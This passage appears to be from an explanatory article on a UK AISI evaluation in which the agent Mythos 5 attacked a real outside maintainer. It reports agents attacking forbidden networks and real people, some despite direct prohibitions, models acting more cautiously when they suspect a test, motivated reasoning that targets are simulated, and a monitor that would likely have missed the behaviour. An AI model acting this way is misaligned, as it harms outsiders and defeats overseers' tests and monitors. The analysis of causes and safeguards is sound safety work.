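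The last column helps explain the low rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack if that were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate could be higher in longer tests.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether they behave as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

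The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of Mythos 5.1 runs in its own simulations, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. The institute's figure of 0.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is safe in general.

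Suspicion can also bias the results the other way. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, and it might attack less if it believed that the targets were real. But Mythos 5 said that a real maintainer was simulated, so an attack can cause harm even when the model says that nobody is real. The researchers recommend treating misconduct in simulations as important evidence even when the model has noticed the simulation.

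### A mistaken belief or too little concern

The simplest explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the real world for part of the test. Its instructions described a competition, everything else in the exercise was artificial, and it often stated that the maintainer was simulated. This explanation is more persuasive for four earlier incidents that Anthropic found in its own testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models in those incidents gained access to outside systems after operators wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet.

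The replays are evidence against an honest mistake, since correcting the mistake did not stop the attack, but they do not rule it out. A model that answers a direct question correctly may still rely on a different assumption when it returns to a long task, and researchers have no independent way to check what it assumes.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call motivated reasoning, in which Mythos 5 tended to reach whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted as a target because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17 per cent of answers, Mythos 5 argued that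 the maintainer could not be an outsider because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on one, which assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack.

Every invalid argument the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Poor reasoning alone would probably produce some errors in the other direction, and less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. Another model assessed the new evidence in 25 replays with all the clarifications. It judged that the evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, towards a link in one, and neither way in six.

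Reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning, but the published evidence that it did so here is weak. Anthropic does use reinforcement learning. Its search for similar incidents included records from reinforcement learning environments, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, covers the monitoring of this training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that adopt convenient conclusions, true or not, when these help to complete a task. They lacked information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

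Suppose an agent trains on hacking exercises in which every person is simulated and only finding the flag earns reward. Checking whether someone is real takes time and never helps the agent, because the assumption that everyone is simulated is always correct in training. The robot in the doorway example similarly had no reason to learn caution, because its partner almost never got in its way.

### Was the set-up to blame?

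Some observers put more of the responsibility on the people running the tests. Willison (2026), a software blogger, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation" with the safety filters off. Forkast reports that Anthropic had taken a similar view of three of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

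There is a good case for this view. The institute opened the internet connection, without which nothing the agent did could have reached the maintainer. It also disabled the safeguards and had no monitoring designed to catch misconduct as it happened. Some of its instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent could only fail the task or break a rule. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with this fault.

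But the set-up does not explain why the models behaved so differently. In the 100 challenges, they faced the same kinds of simulated obstacles, yet their rates ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. UK AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, but says agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. According to eWeek, Anthropic also later said that both security controls and model behaviour had contributed.

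The two explanations can both be true, since either a closed network or a more careful agent would have protected the maintainer. The replays can help divide responsibility among models, but not between Mythos 5 and the institute, because every replay kept the conditions that made the attack seem possible. Testing the effect of the set-up would require changing it, for example by giving the same model a solvable task or telling it at the outset to leave outsiders alone.

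### Recognising people and giving them weight

A simple model of the agent's choice shows why a constraint that protects people needs both recognition and concern. Let g be what the agent gains from an attack, h the harm if the target is a real person, p the agent's estimate of the probability that the target is real, and w the weight it gives to harming people. The agent attacks if

g > w p h.

Suppose g is 10 and h is 200. For an agent that gives harm its full weight (w = 1) but sees only a 2 per cent chance that the maintainer is real, the weighted expected harm is 4. It is also 4 for an agent that is certain the maintainer is real but gives harm a weight of 0.02. Both agents attack because 4 is less than g, so an observer who sees only the attacks cannot tell them apart.

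The two agents need different remedies, because better evidence would stop the first once its estimate rose above 5 per cent but would not affect the second. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 makes such a calculation. If its answers to direct questions reflect the estimate it acts on, the replays suggest that it gave too little weight to harm. If it went back to assuming a simulation whenever it resumed the task, the problem was at least partly a failure to recognise that the situation was real.

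In earlier methods for gridworlds and robot teams, the designer specifies where the people are and what counts as harm, so the agent does not have to recognise real people itself. A penalty for harming real people, however large, has no effect on an agent that classifies them as simulated. If the agent also benefits from that classification, its judgement is a poor basis for deciding when the constraint applies.

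A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

A designer could instead require the agent to treat everyone it meets as real unless the operator confirms otherwise. In a simulation, this would reduce task performance somewhat but hurt nobody. The three attacks that continued despite a direct prohibition suggest that a written rule would not be enough for a model like Mythos 5. UK AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves, and it is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. These measures block the agent's access to outsiders whether or not it believes they are real.
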